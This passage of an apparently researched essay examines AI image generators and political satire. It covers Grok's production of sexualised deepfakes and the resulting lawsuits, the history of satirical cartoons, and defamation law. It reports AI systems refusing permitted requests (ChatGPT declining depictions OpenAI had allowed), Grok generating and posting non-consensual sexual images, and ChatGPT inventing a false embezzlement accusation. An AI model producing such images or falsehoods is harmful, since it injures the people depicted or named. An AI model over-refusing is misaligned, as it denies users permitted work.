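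The restrictions had some effect. In samples that AI Forensics took on 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10 per cent of the images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the new rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics analysed two thousand conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and that some of it included deepfakes of political figures.

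Attorneys general from more than thirty US states and territories, including Oregon and Virginia, signed a letter to xAI that month. According to the Illinois Attorney General's announcement, they asked how the company would make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images and wanted people to be able to stop Grok from editing their content.

In June 2026 WIRED searched hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of well-known women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the women included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress. Some videos showed women partly clothed and held captive by a giant man. A filter that checks only for nudity, or for requests to remove clothes, could easily miss such a scene. Researchers told WIRED that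 xAI's newer filters appeared to have reduced undressing edits of real people. The companies removed the material after WIRED asked about it.

WIRED also tried the problematic prompts on Grok's competitors. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one and then made an image of a celebrity in a giant's hand. These results are useful evidence that the other companies' filters were stricter, but they give little indication of how often those filters fail.

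Canada's privacy commissioner also investigated and formally found that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards and had not yet shown that its later safeguards worked, IBTimes UK reported.

### What Virginia and Oregon allege

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, and several of its subsidiaries. Both states rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice, whatever the companies had promised. No court has ruled on these claims.

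The states say the weakness was deliberate. Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made a similar accusation in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (2026), citing the company's promotion of a "spicy mode".

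*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which SpaceX blamed users, saying that people who tried to make sexual images of minors had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company also said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections, which are meant to block explicit images of minors or real people. The claim about circumvention is hard to reconcile with what AI Forensics observed on X in December, at least for the bikini edits. It may be truer of the more explicit material, which the statement mainly addressed.

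Blair and Lewis (2026) reported in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* that Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation. Oregon law allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, so total penalties will depend heavily on what the courts count as one violation. SpaceX had already told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities related to Grok.

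DiResta and Szóka had suggested this legal route in January, arguing that a company that announces "zero tolerance" for certain images and then allows them may have deceived its customers. If the courts agree, states could enforce a provider's published rules as promises. Providers would then have a good reason to make their filters match their policies, but they could also protect themselves by promising less. Promising less would not protect them from Oregon's claim about inadequate safeguards, because that claim doesn't depend on a promise.

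### Harmless requests that generators refuse

Wrongful refusals leave much less evidence. In November 2024, a user asked Adobe's image generator, Firefly, for an emoji with Donald Trump's hair and got a message that the request did not meet Adobe's content requirements. In *Refine your content policies, please*, wallander (2024) asked Adobe whether its AI could really not tell "a silly request like this" from a malicious deepfake.

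Other users replied that Adobe doesn't want its generator to depict real people in any form, so that businesses can use the pictures without worrying about lawsuits. If they were right, Firefly applied the rule correctly, and this was not strictly over-refusal. Adobe's business customers may well prefer such a rule.

ChatGPT's refusals in the Tow Center test are a better candidate for over-refusal. Almost seven months after OpenAI lifted its ban on depicting adult public figures, ChatGPT still declined to show about half of the fifteen people in the test. Some of them may have opted out. ChatGPT may also have been enforcing a rule against deception, since a realistic picture of someone at a protest they never attended could mislead people. If neither explanation applies, ChatGPT was refusing pictures that OpenAI had decided to allow. An outsider can't tell the reason from the refusal alone,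 and the same is true of Meta AI's refusal to depict Swift.

Companies sometimes respond to a scandal by refusing far more than necessary. DiResta and Szóka recall that after Gemini drew Black and Asian Nazis, Google switched off Gemini's image generation until it had fixed the problem. They prefer this to Musk's decision to start charging for Grok's images. Google's approach was safer, but it also stopped people from using Gemini to make cartoons of ministers.

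Even xAI's narrower restriction of January 2026 rules out some political humour. It covers edits that put any real person in revealing clothing, which would include the picture of himself that Musk shared. It would also stop a user from turning a photograph of Venn into the emperor with no clothes, a familiar way to mock a leader whom nobody dares to contradict. The restriction seems justified, given what most users were asking for, and the user can still draw the emperor by hand.

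### Models outside any filter

All these filters run on the provider's computers, so they don't apply to open-weight models that people have downloaded. Users can also train such a model further to reproduce a particular person. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and stores what is learned from a set of new pictures in a small separate file. People share these files online, so one person's work lets thousands of others make images of the same face.

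Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Hugging Face and Civitai, two large websites that host downloadable image models. They found almost 35,000 versions customised to depict identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these versions almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 they studied more closely, 96 per cent depicted women. Many had tags or descriptions that suggested a sexual purpose, even though the sites' terms forbid such use.

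The researchers made no pictures, so they measured how many tools were available rather than how much abuse resulted. They did not report how many of the models depicted politicians, but their sample included models of Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. This matters for local politics because anyone with a good home computer and a small collection of photographs of a town councillor can train a model to draw her.

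A provider's rule can therefore make an image of Venn harder to get, but not impossible. The Grok episode is strong evidence that strict filters do more than send abusers elsewhere. Open-weight models had been available for years when xAI added its editing feature, and DiResta and Szóka write that researchers had expected this sort of abuse to stay in obscure corners of the internet. Yet Nolan describes a 24-hour analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh in which Grok's account produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, while the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79.

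That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it leaves out pictures that people make on their own computers and never post. Still, the numbers fell quickly once xAI restricted the tool, so many of Grok's users evidently wanted these images only as long as they were easy to make. A refusal stops casual users like these far more reliably than determined ones, which is a strong argument for a strict filter on nudes of Venn. But the casual users who request the puppet cartoon are mostly citizens with a point to make about a pipeline, and few of them will learn to run their own model if the generator refuses.

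## What makes an image satire

Satire differs from other ridicule because it makes a critical point. Around 1871 the American cartoonist Thomas Nast drew William "Boss" Tweed with a bag of money for a head. Tweed ran Tammany Hall, the Democratic Party organisation that controlled New York. Nast called the drawing "The Brains", and his point was that money had won Tweed's side a party convention.

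Parody is the imitation of a recognisable work, style or person for comic or critical effect. In *The Nightmare* (1832), the French artist Honoré Daumier imitated Henry Fuseli's famous painting of a demon crouched on a sleeping woman. Daumier replaced the woman with General Lafayette, who had helped Louis-Philippe become king of France, and the demon with a giant pear, which French readers knew as a symbol of the king.

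A caricature is a likeness that exaggerates someone's features or traits. Royal Collection Trust's *High Spirits*, a catalogue of Georgian comic prints, distinguishes caricature from satire in much the same way. A cartoon of Clara Venn that only doubles the size of her chin is a caricature. A plain insult belittles its target without making a critical point, as when someone writes "ugly" across Venn's official portrait.

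These categories overlap. Parody and caricature describe how an artist made a picture, while satire and insult describe what the picture is for. Daumier made his parody *The Nightmare* satirical by including a paper near Lafayette's hand that lists the king's broken promises. The drawing of Venn's chin could be satire or insult, so a prompt that asks only for "a caricature of Clara Venn" doesn't show which one the user wants.

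Scholars disagree about whether satire has a strict definition. Many prefer a loose list of typical features, such as moral criticism, amusement and exaggeration, and count a work as satire if it has enough of them. Declercq (2018), in *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, objects that this approach is too broad. Picasso's *Guernica* is grotesque, exaggerated and morally serious, yet hardly anyone calls it satire. Declercq argues that satire must aim both to critique and to entertain, with neither purpose merely a means to the other. By critique he means committed moral opposition, backed by an analysis of what is socially wrong with the target. A cartoonist who mocks Venn's pipeline but doesn't much care whether it gets built might fail that test, even though the drawing makes a critical point.

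*A Brief Definition of Satire* (Holman, 1980) requires satire to aim at "improving human institutions or humanity". Declercq requires only a moral motivation, which can be badly misguided, and he counts the Nazis' antisemitic magazine *Die Brennessel* as satire. His definition is more useful for writing rules because it separates whether an image is satire from whether it is acceptable.

### Three campaigns of ridicule

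Political cartoonists have often made their points by degrading people. In 1792 the London printmaker James Gillray drew the Prince of Wales, later George IV, sprawled in a chair after a huge meal. The Met's *A Voluptuary Under the Horrors of Digestion* describes an overflowing chamber pot on top of his unpaid bills, and remedies for piles, bad breath and venereal disease. The print was about the prince's fitness to rule as well as his body. Taxpayers had a stake in his habits because, according to the gallery Nottingham Contemporary, taxes rose in this period partly to pay his debts. *The Wine Duty, or the Triumph of Bacchus & Silenus* explains that Gillray also drew the minister William Pitt and his colleague Henry Dundas as Bacchus, the god of wine, and his companion Silenus when Pitt's government proposed higher duties on wine in 1796.

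The authorities arrested Gillray only once, in January 1796, over one of his milder prints. It showed the prince staggering in drunk to meet his newborn daughter while two opposition politicians kissed the baby's bottom. The print parodied the Wise Men's visit to the infant Jesus, which gave the authorities a religious pretext. Laura Gascoigne reports in *The Spectator* that they dropped the blasphemy charge after Gillray met the politician George Canning, and that he was receiving a government pension eighteen months later.

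The prince tried to suppress prints through the law and then with money. In 1812 the Solicitor General called a print by George Cruikshank "most indecent" but advised against a prosecution, because it would be too difficult to explain to a court why the picture was libellous. After the prince became king in 1820, his agents paid printmakers to stop. One of them, John Lewis Marks, took £75 for three sketches and promised not to draw the king's mistress. Royal Collection Trust notes that he continued to draw her and collect payments.

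Louis-Philippe took the French throne in 1830 promising a free press, but within months a new law punished attacks on his authority with up to five years in prison. In June 1831 the magazine *La Caricature* printed an unsigned drawing of a mason who looked like the king, plastering over the traces of the revolution that had brought him to power. At his trial, the publisher, Charles Philipon, argued that a resemblance proved nothing. He sketched the king four times, each time looking less like a face and more like a pear, and asked at which sketch the crime stopped. The court sentenced him to six months in prison and a 2,000-franc fine (Mainardi, 2020, *Of Pears and Kings*). Philipon responded by commissioning drawings of pears from every artist he employed. When a later judgment required another of his papers to print the court's ruling, he set the text in the shape of a pear.

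Daumier, one of those artists, went further in *Gargantua*, published in December 1831. The Dutch periodical *De Boekenwereld. Jaargang 5* describes the picture as showing the king as Rabelais's giant glutton, seated on a commode. Starving Parisians give up their last food and belongings, officials carry these to his mouth in baskets, and he excretes titles and decorations for other officials to collect. Parliament had just granted the king 18 million francs a year. The disgusting part of the picture is essential to its argument because it shows what the king gave back and to whom.

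The police seized the print and ordered the publishing house to destroy the stone it was printed from. At the trial in February 1832, the two sides disputed whether Gargantua represented the king or only the royal budget, according to Rhizome's *Honore Daumier's caricature "Gargantua" censored by French government*. The court convicted Daumier, his publisher and his printer, but only Daumier went to prison. In 1835, after someone tried to assassinate the king, the government brought back pre-publication censorship, and Philipon closed *La Caricature*.

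Nast produced more than 140 cartoons of Tweed, whose circle stole an estimated $45 million from New York. In one, Tweed is a fat Roman emperor watching a tiger, the symbol of Tammany Hall, maul a woman who represents the American republic. According to Nast, a lawyer for Tweed offered him $100,000 to leave for Europe, and he bargained the offer up to $500,000 before refusing. The Museum of the City of New York's *Thomas Nast takes down Tammany* recounts that Tweed's allies also threatened to boycott textbooks from Nast's publisher, Harper's. Harper's stood by Nast, and a court convicted Tweed of corruption in 1873.

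### The argument for protecting cruel ridicule

The argument is based on unequal power. Venn can approve a pipeline across a farm, and the farmer can do little except complain, so it seems fair for people who hold office to face some humiliation.

But powerful people have long used ridicule too. During George III's illness in 1788–89, the Prince of Wales's staff helped plan political prints to send by mail coach to every town in the kingdom. Gillray drew opposition politicians while receiving his government pension, and the White House now posts its own memes. The case for letting people mock Venn still holds, but it doesn't support a government that mocks a private citizen, and it gives little support to anyone who mocks a town councillor over something unrelated to the job.

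The next premise is that ridicule reaches people whom argument does not. *The Political Cartoonist Who Helped Lead to 'Boss' Tweed's Downfall* (Roos, 2022) describes how New Yorkers pasted Nast's cartoons on tavern walls, where people who couldn't read could follow them. Tweed supposedly complained that his voters couldn't read but could see "them damn pictures". The Museum of the City of New York calls the remark a legend, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Drawing criticism* (2019) words it differently. French governments had the same worry about pictures and censored them more harshly than text.

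The pictures' political effect is less certain. A first run of a Georgian satirical print was about 500 copies, and a print cost shillings when a footman earned £8 a year. Louis-Sébastien Mercier, a French visitor to London, thought that people looked at the prints, smiled and forgot them. Roos writes that a secret ledger obtained by the *New-York Times* was what brought Tweed down, though the historian Fiona Halloran thinks the cartoons had "an outsized effect" on the campaign. Louis-Philippe stayed on his throne until 1848 despite the caricatures of him as a pear. Declercq concluded in The Philosophers' Magazine that the evidence is "stacked against the political impact of the genre".

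The premise is true in a weaker form. Ridicule lets people who would never write or read a pamphlet take part in criticising their rulers, whether or not a minister loses office. But a picture can persuade without evidence as well as without argument, and a drawing that falsely showed Venn pocketing cash would reach the same people as the puppet.

The last premise is that officials can't be trusted to judge ridicule of themselves. Louis-Philippe broke his promise within months, and most of the prints that George IV's agents suppressed concerned his mistress. But a state still has to be able to examine jokes, or it could not act on a threat disguised as one. Daumier drew workers hanging a giant pear, and Philipon published a drawing of a pear-shaped monument on the spot where Louis XVI was guillotined, which led to another trial, according to Cabinet (2005).

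The same history suggests a partial answer, since jurors often refused to convict Philipon and the government's own lawyer advised leaving Cruikshank's print alone. The premise counts against OpenAI's opt-out list and is a good reason to keep the decision away from Venn and her colleagues, but it is a poor reason to make no decision.

How much this argument protects depends on which premise it relies on most. In 2016 the German comedian Jan Böhmermann read out a deliberately obscene poem about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The publisher Mathias Döpfner defended it as a moral act against an undemocratic ruler. Guy Verhofstadt, a member of the European Parliament, found it distasteful but thought a free society had to allow it. Declercq considers these very different defences, the first of speaking truth to power and the second of tolerating ridicule. The premises about power and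 reach support Döpfner's defence and cover only ridicule with a point. Distrust of the judge supports Verhofstadt's, because if nobody can reliably separate satire from insult, protecting satire means tolerating a good deal of insult. American law also leans towards tolerating insult, most famously in *Hustler v. Falwell*.

### Three possible marks of satire

An AI provider can't have a jury judge every cartoon, so it needs signs that a model or a moderator could look for. An identifiable critical point is the obvious candidate because it comes from the definition of satire. It distinguishes the puppet cartoon from the scrawled-on portrait, which makes no such point.

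Many harmless jokes also lack a satirical point. Mainardi compares many of the pears to schoolyard taunts about the king's looks, and a producer of the BBC panel show *Mock the Week* described the show as "jokes about politicians being fat and ugly". Declercq calls such material pseudo-satire, but few people would want to ban it. People can also easily invent a point afterwards. When the comedian Frankie Boyle joked about the disability of a celebrity's son, a Channel 4 spokesperson defended the jokes as "satirical comment" on people who live their lives in the media.

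Even when an image makes a real point, viewers can find it hard to see. The commentary *The Presentation, or The Wise Men's Offering*, named after the print that led to Gillray's arrest, bases its reading on the identity of the woman holding the baby. The British Museum calls her only "a stout and florid woman", and an old annotation names her as Mrs Fitzherbert. The commentary identifies her as Mother Windsor, a well-known brothel keeper, which would make the print an accusation that the prince and his political friends were prostituting themselves. A viewer who didn't recognise her would miss that accusation. Experts also disagree about the work of living cartoonists. University of Technology Sydney (2026) describes a heated debate over how to interpret Cathy Wilcox's cartoon "Grass roots", on which the Australian Press Council had ruled.

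Exaggeration is easier to detect, and it usually warns viewers not to take a picture literally. But some satire doesn't exaggerate. Suppose that an opponent of the pipeline makes a flattering poster of Venn with the words "Thank you, Minister, from your friends in gas". Anyone who hasn't heard about the donations will take it for an advertisement. Exaggeration can also mislead people. Gillray drew Napoleon as a tiny tyrant, "Little Boney", and Gascoigne points out that the image lasted although Napoleon was taller than average. Even a picture that is obviously unreal can be harmful. Nast's drawings of Irish and Black Americans as monkeys were racist, although nobody took them literally. Exaggeration is therefore better evidence of whether a picture will deceive people than of whether it is satire.

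Many cartoonists would choose the third mark, aiming at the powerful. The American cartoonist Herbert Block, known as Herblock, considered cartooning "particularly suited to scoffing at the high and the mighty". But a picture can have two targets. Declercq regards the cartoons of the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* as satire because they attacked religious and political authority, though he thinks their blunt style also perpetuated racist stereotypes. The rat picture of Venn has the same problem if it also mocks her religion.

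This mark also depends on who decides which people are powerful. Antisemites have long portrayed Jews as secret rulers, so a model that accepted the artist's view of who was powerful would accept *Die Brennessel* as satire. Satire can also have ordinary targets, such as voters who knew about Venn's donors and re-elected her anyway. The target's power is a reason to protect a picture more strongly, but it doesn't determine whether the picture is satire.

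### When a machine draws the cartoon

Gillray and Daumier had to master etching or lithography to publish insulting caricatures. Now a user can get a competent cartoon of Venn in seconds. Joe Dworetzky, a journalist and self-taught cartoonist, used ChatGPT to illustrate the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In *Pursuing ‘Joe-Ness’* (2026), he recalls that it produced cartoons ten times faster than he could and that they were "way beyond my skill level". He and a colleague still chose which animal each person would be, and he added captions and dialogue. When he later tried to make ChatGPT imitate his own awkward drawings, it kept improving them, which he disliked.

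Dworetzky compares such work to photography, which people dismissed as mechanical reproduction until they accepted that the photographer's control over the scene made it art. If he is right, whoever supplies the critical point is the satirist, even if that person can't draw. Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, quoted in The Daily Cartoonist's *AI as Cartoonist's Assistant*, says a presidential caricature without wit or commentary arguably isn't a political cartoon.

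Many professional cartoonists reject these tools. Anderson (2026), in *Statement*, announced that the campaign group Cartoonists Rights would not use generative AI or hire people who do. After the *Baltimore Sun* ran an AI-generated editorial cartoon on 4 September 2026, Murphy (2026), in *An Open Letter to the Publisher and Editors of the Baltimore Sun*, condemned AI on behalf of American editorial cartoonists for "theft from artists" and its threat to original thought. These are serious complaints about how companies build and use image generators, but they don't show that a generated picture can't be satire. Rogers (2026), in *Open Letter on AI use in editorial cartooning*, did argue that the *Sun*'s picture was not satire, but mainly because it amounted to an advertisement for local shops, an objection that would apply equally to a hand-drawn version.

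Some cartoonists welcome amateur satirists. The Chinese-Australian artist Badiucao told University of Technology Sydney (2025) that online tools were "helping ordinary people keep [political satire] booming". Satire that needs no skill is hardly new. The pear caricature of King Louis-Philippe spread partly because a child could chalk it on a wall.

The volume of images is new. One historian estimates that London publishers issued about 20,000 different satirical prints between 1770 and 1830, while OpenAI's users make billions of images a week. AI's speed can also help satirists. The animator Mark Fiore normally needs two or three days for a basic animation, and he wants to use AI to answer false stories before they spread. Speed helps partisans just as much, and Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan’s 2024 Protests* (2026) describes cute AI imagery as a possible new tactic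 in political warfare.

It has also become harder to find someone who will answer for a picture. The drawing of the mason in *La Caricature* was unsigned, but the court could still try Philipon as its publisher. Popverse's *The Baltimore Sun’s AI cartoons have drawn a blistering response* (2026) reports that the *Sun* credited its AI cartoons only to its "editorial staff", but readers still knew which newspaper was responsible. Signing a cartoon can be dangerous. PEN America reported that Adam Zyglis of the *Buffalo News* received death threats over a cartoon about floods in Texas. Someone who mocks a minister from an anonymous account avoids that danger. But if the puppet cartoon is posted anonymously and shows a company that never gave Venn any money holding one of her strings, there may be nobody to print a correction.

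## When an image defames a politician

If a cartoon shows a company holding one of Clara Venn's puppet strings when it never gave her money, the company and Venn might both sue for defamation. Defamation is publishing a false statement of fact that harms an identifiable person's reputation. Showing the statement to one other person counts as publication. A true statement can't defame Venn, however much it hurts her. A pure insult can't either, because nobody can prove it true or false.

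A court has to decide what claim, if any, viewers would take from a picture, because the picture itself contains no sentences. Viewers who see a photograph of Venn's hand closing on an envelope, with a pipeline executive across the table, will think that the two met and that she took something from him. Most will also infer a bribe, and courts treat such inferences as part of the picture's meaning. The words around a picture can change that meaning. The photograph is an accusation under the headline "Minister paid in cash", but not under "A scene from the new play about the pipeline", provided that readers notice the words.

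### What the publisher knew

American politicians must also prove something about the publisher's state of mind. In March 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement to raise money for the defence of Martin Luther King Jr. The National Constitution Center's *New York Times Company v. Sullivan* reproduces the advertisement, which contained several errors about how the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of the city's police, sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000.

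The US Supreme Court overturned that award in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It ruled that public officials must prove "actual malice" to win damages for a falsehood about their official conduct. This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed "reckless disregard" for whether it was, and has little to do with spite. The Court wanted debate on public issues to be "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open", and people who argue about government will sometimes get their facts wrong. It extended the rule to other public figures in 1967. A private person can win by proving a lesser fault, such as carelessness, partly because private people have fewer ways to answer a lie in public.

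In the case of Venn and the envelope, the rule treats the person who made the fake differently from the people who share it. The maker knows that the scene is invented. A follower who reposts the picture believing it is genuine probably lacks actual malice, even if her post does most of the damage. The maker might reply that he sincerely thought Venn was taking bribes and made the picture only to illustrate that belief. That could be a real defence, because what matters is whether he knew the accusation was false. But courts accept the fabrication of a story as evidence of actual malice, and a jury may well wonder why someone with good grounds for the accusation needed to invent a photograph.

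Politicians can sometimes satisfy the rule, at least at the start of a case. In April 2026 the Delaware Superior Court let California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proceed with a $787 million suit in *Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026). The judge found it conceivable that Fox knew its statements about him were false, though Newsom still has to prove that it did.

### A parody that nobody believed

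In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a fake advertisement for the liqueur Campari. The real advertisements were interviews with celebrities about their "first time", meaning their first time drinking Campari. *Hustler*'s version used the name and picture of Jerry Falwell, a famous Baptist preacher and political commentator, and had him describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody - not to be taken seriously".

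Falwell sued the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt, for invasion of privacy, libel (defamation in writing or pictures) and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge threw out the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody "as describing actual facts" about Falwell. It still awarded him $100,000 for emotional distress, plus $50,000 in punitive damages from each defendant. An appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that whether the parody was true did not matter if publishing it was outrageous enough.

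In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court voted 8–0 to reverse an award to Falwell for emotional distress over a parody of him. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion held that a public figure can't recover for emotional distress over such a publication without showing that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The jury had already found that the parody stated no facts, so Falwell couldn't meet this requirement.

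Rehnquist relied heavily on the history of cartoons. He described Thomas Nast's attacks on Boss Tweed as a "graphic vendetta" and recalled an early cartoon of George Washington as an ass. Cartoonists, he wrote, often exploit people's physical traits or embarrassments to hurt them, yet American political discourse "would have been considerably poorer without them". He called the *Hustler* parody "at best a distant cousin" of these drawings. If a principled standard could separate the two, the public would probably lose little, but "we doubt that there is any such standard". Outrageousness was certainly not one, because it would let jurors punish a publisher for a picture that offended their tastes or politics.

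Rehnquist's history is somewhat selective. He had no doubt that Nast and others had affected public debate, although the evidence for that is mixed, and he didn't mention Nast's racist drawings. His main argument still holds because it depends on how juries behave. A juror who likes the pipeline will find the puppet cartoon of Venn more outrageous than a juror who hates the pipeline will.

The decision limits the damages American courts can award, but an AI provider can still refuse to generate the same parody. If the provider bans "humiliating" pictures, though, its moderators have to apply a subjective standard, much like the "outrageousness" test that Rehnquist didn't want jurors to apply.

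### Calling it an opinion

Someone who shares the envelope picture might add "just my opinion" to avoid liability. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co* (1990). Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach in Ohio, had testified at a hearing and later in court about a brawl at a match. A newspaper columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied under oath. The Ohio courts treated the column as opinion, partly because it appeared on the sports page under the words "TD Says" (TD were the columnist's initials).

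The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that a person who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts that support the charge, and that those words "can cause as much damage to reputation" as the bare accusation. The Court therefore refused to create a separate protection for anything labelled opinion. The law already protected real opinions in two ways. A plaintiff can sue over a statement on a matter of public concern only if it can be proved false, at least when the defendant is part of the media, and only if people could reasonably take it as stating actual facts. The charge against Milkovich met both conditions, since a court could compare his two sets of testimony. But the Court thought nobody could sue over the remark that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin.

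The second limit matters most for cartoons. The Court gave the example of a developer who sued a newspaper for reporting that people called his negotiating position "blackmail". He lost because the reports described the negotiations accurately and "even the most careless reader" would have recognised the word as exaggeration. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co* quotes the lawyers Len Niehoff and Ashley Messenger, who think *Milkovich* changed few outcomes. Defence lawyers simply replaced "opinion" with "rhetorical hyperbole" in their briefs.

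### When a picture loses its caption

English law differs, and one of its leading cases involved faked sexual pictures. The *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, published photographs of two near-naked models who appeared to be having sex, with the faces of the actors Anne Charleston and Ian Smith added. Charleston and Smith played Madge and Harold Bishop in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. The case summary *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another* gives the headline as "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" The article explained that the pictures came from a pornographic computer game and that the actors were its "unwitting" stars.

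The actors conceded that the article as a whole didn't defame them. They argued that many people read only headlines and look at pictures, and would think the actors had agreed to pose. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument in *Charleston v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (1995). According to Tan's law report, *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines* (1995), Lord Bridge said that a jury must take "the bane and antidote" together. English law assigns a publication a single meaning, the one that an ordinary, reasonable reader would take from all of it, and people who looked only at the pictures could hardly be called reasonable readers.

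The ruling doesn't let publishers put a correction wherever they like. Lord Nicholls warned that those who print defamatory headlines are "playing with fire", because an ordinary reader may not notice an explanation tucked away further down. The Independent's report of the Court of Appeal's earlier decision in the case made a similar point about disclaimers placed where readers might not look.

If someone copies only the photographs and posts them elsewhere, the new post is a separate publication without the explanation, so the newspaper's text would be little help to the person who posted it. The same can easily happen to the picture of Venn and the envelope. Its maker may post it with the caption "AI satire", and a stranger may then save the image without the caption. An AI provider never sees the caption, so it would have to put any antidote inside the image, and somebody could still crop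 it out.

Lord Bridge's reasonable reader also fits newspapers better than posts read on a phone. In *Stocker v Stocker* (2019), the UK Supreme Court told judges to remember that people scroll through Facebook quickly and don't stop to analyse each post, so a court may give little weight to a correction three replies below the picture of Venn.

The Defamation Act 2013, which covers England and Wales, added a requirement that a statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation to count as defamatory. Courts look at who saw it and what effect it had, as well as what it meant. The envelope picture might not meet this requirement if nine friends saw it and all knew it was a joke, but it probably would if it reached a million voters.

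American law has a related claim, false light, for pictures that mislead without damaging a reputation. It covers publicity that portrays someone falsely in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Suppose a photorealistic image shows Venn sobbing at the funeral of a pipeline worker she never met. The image may make voters like her more, so it is a poor basis for a defamation claim, but she could still object to the invented grief. Some states, including New York and Florida, reject false light because it overlaps with defamation and could restrict speech. SpaceXSI's ban on depicting people "in a false light" borrows the phrase without the legal conditions.

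### The bribe as a cartoon and as a photograph

Suppose a cartoonist draws Venn stuffing banknotes into an enormous handbag while a pipeline executive pats her on the head, and the drawing appears beside an article about her declared donations. An American court would probably treat the banknotes as it treated the word "blackmail", because readers have the true facts in front of them and will understand the cash as an exaggerated comment on the donations. Venn would have trouble identifying a false statement of fact, and without one her claim for emotional distress would fail as well.

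Venn would have a somewhat better chance in England. She wouldn't need to prove actual malice, and the cartoonist would have to prove the truth of any factual accusation. But the 2013 Act protects honest opinion. The cartoonist would have to show that the picture expressed an opinion and indicated its basis, and that an honest person could have held that opinion on the known facts. An honest person could think that the donations bought her approval.

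The photorealistic picture of the envelope presents a particular event as real. Venn can use her diary or the restaurant's records to show that the meeting never happened, and the picture's maker knew he had invented it. She would have a strong claim in the United States, and also in England if enough people saw the picture and believed it.

The results differ because viewers take the photograph as evidence of an event and the cartoon as a comment on events they already know about. Style helps predict how viewers will read an image but doesn't determine it. A sober pencil drawing captioned "Venn accepts £50,000 at Luigi's, 3 May" is a factual accusation, while a photorealistic image of Venn swimming in a lake of banknotes is not. Even the handbag cartoon starts to look like a factual claim that she takes bribes if readers have never heard of the donations. So OpenAI's "cartoonifying" lowers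 the legal risk without removing it.

### The user, the provider or both

The user who posts the envelope picture has published it, so he is the obvious person to sue. But he may be anonymous or have no money, so Venn's lawyers will also consider suing the company whose model made the image.

If a chatbot shows the picture only to the user who made up the story and asked for it, nobody is misled and Venn's reputation doesn't suffer. A company looks much more like a publisher when its own account posts the picture, as Grok's did on X. If the user posts it, Venn would have to argue that the provider shares responsibility for a falsehood the user invented.

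An American provider might also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that others supply. X can normally rely on it when a user uploads a picture. A provider whose model generated the picture has a weaker case, because the law doesn't protect a company that helped to create the content "in whole or in part". The provider's best reply is that the user came up with the defamatory part.

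The main rulings on AI defamation in 2025 and 2026 concern text, and most involve a falsehood the model invented. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and worked out within 90 minutes that the claim was false.

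A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds, each sufficient by itself, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes the Georgia test for the first ground, which uses almost the same words as the jury's finding about the Campari parody. The decision gives image generators little protection, because Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, while strangers who see the envelope picture on X won't have seen the provider's warnings.

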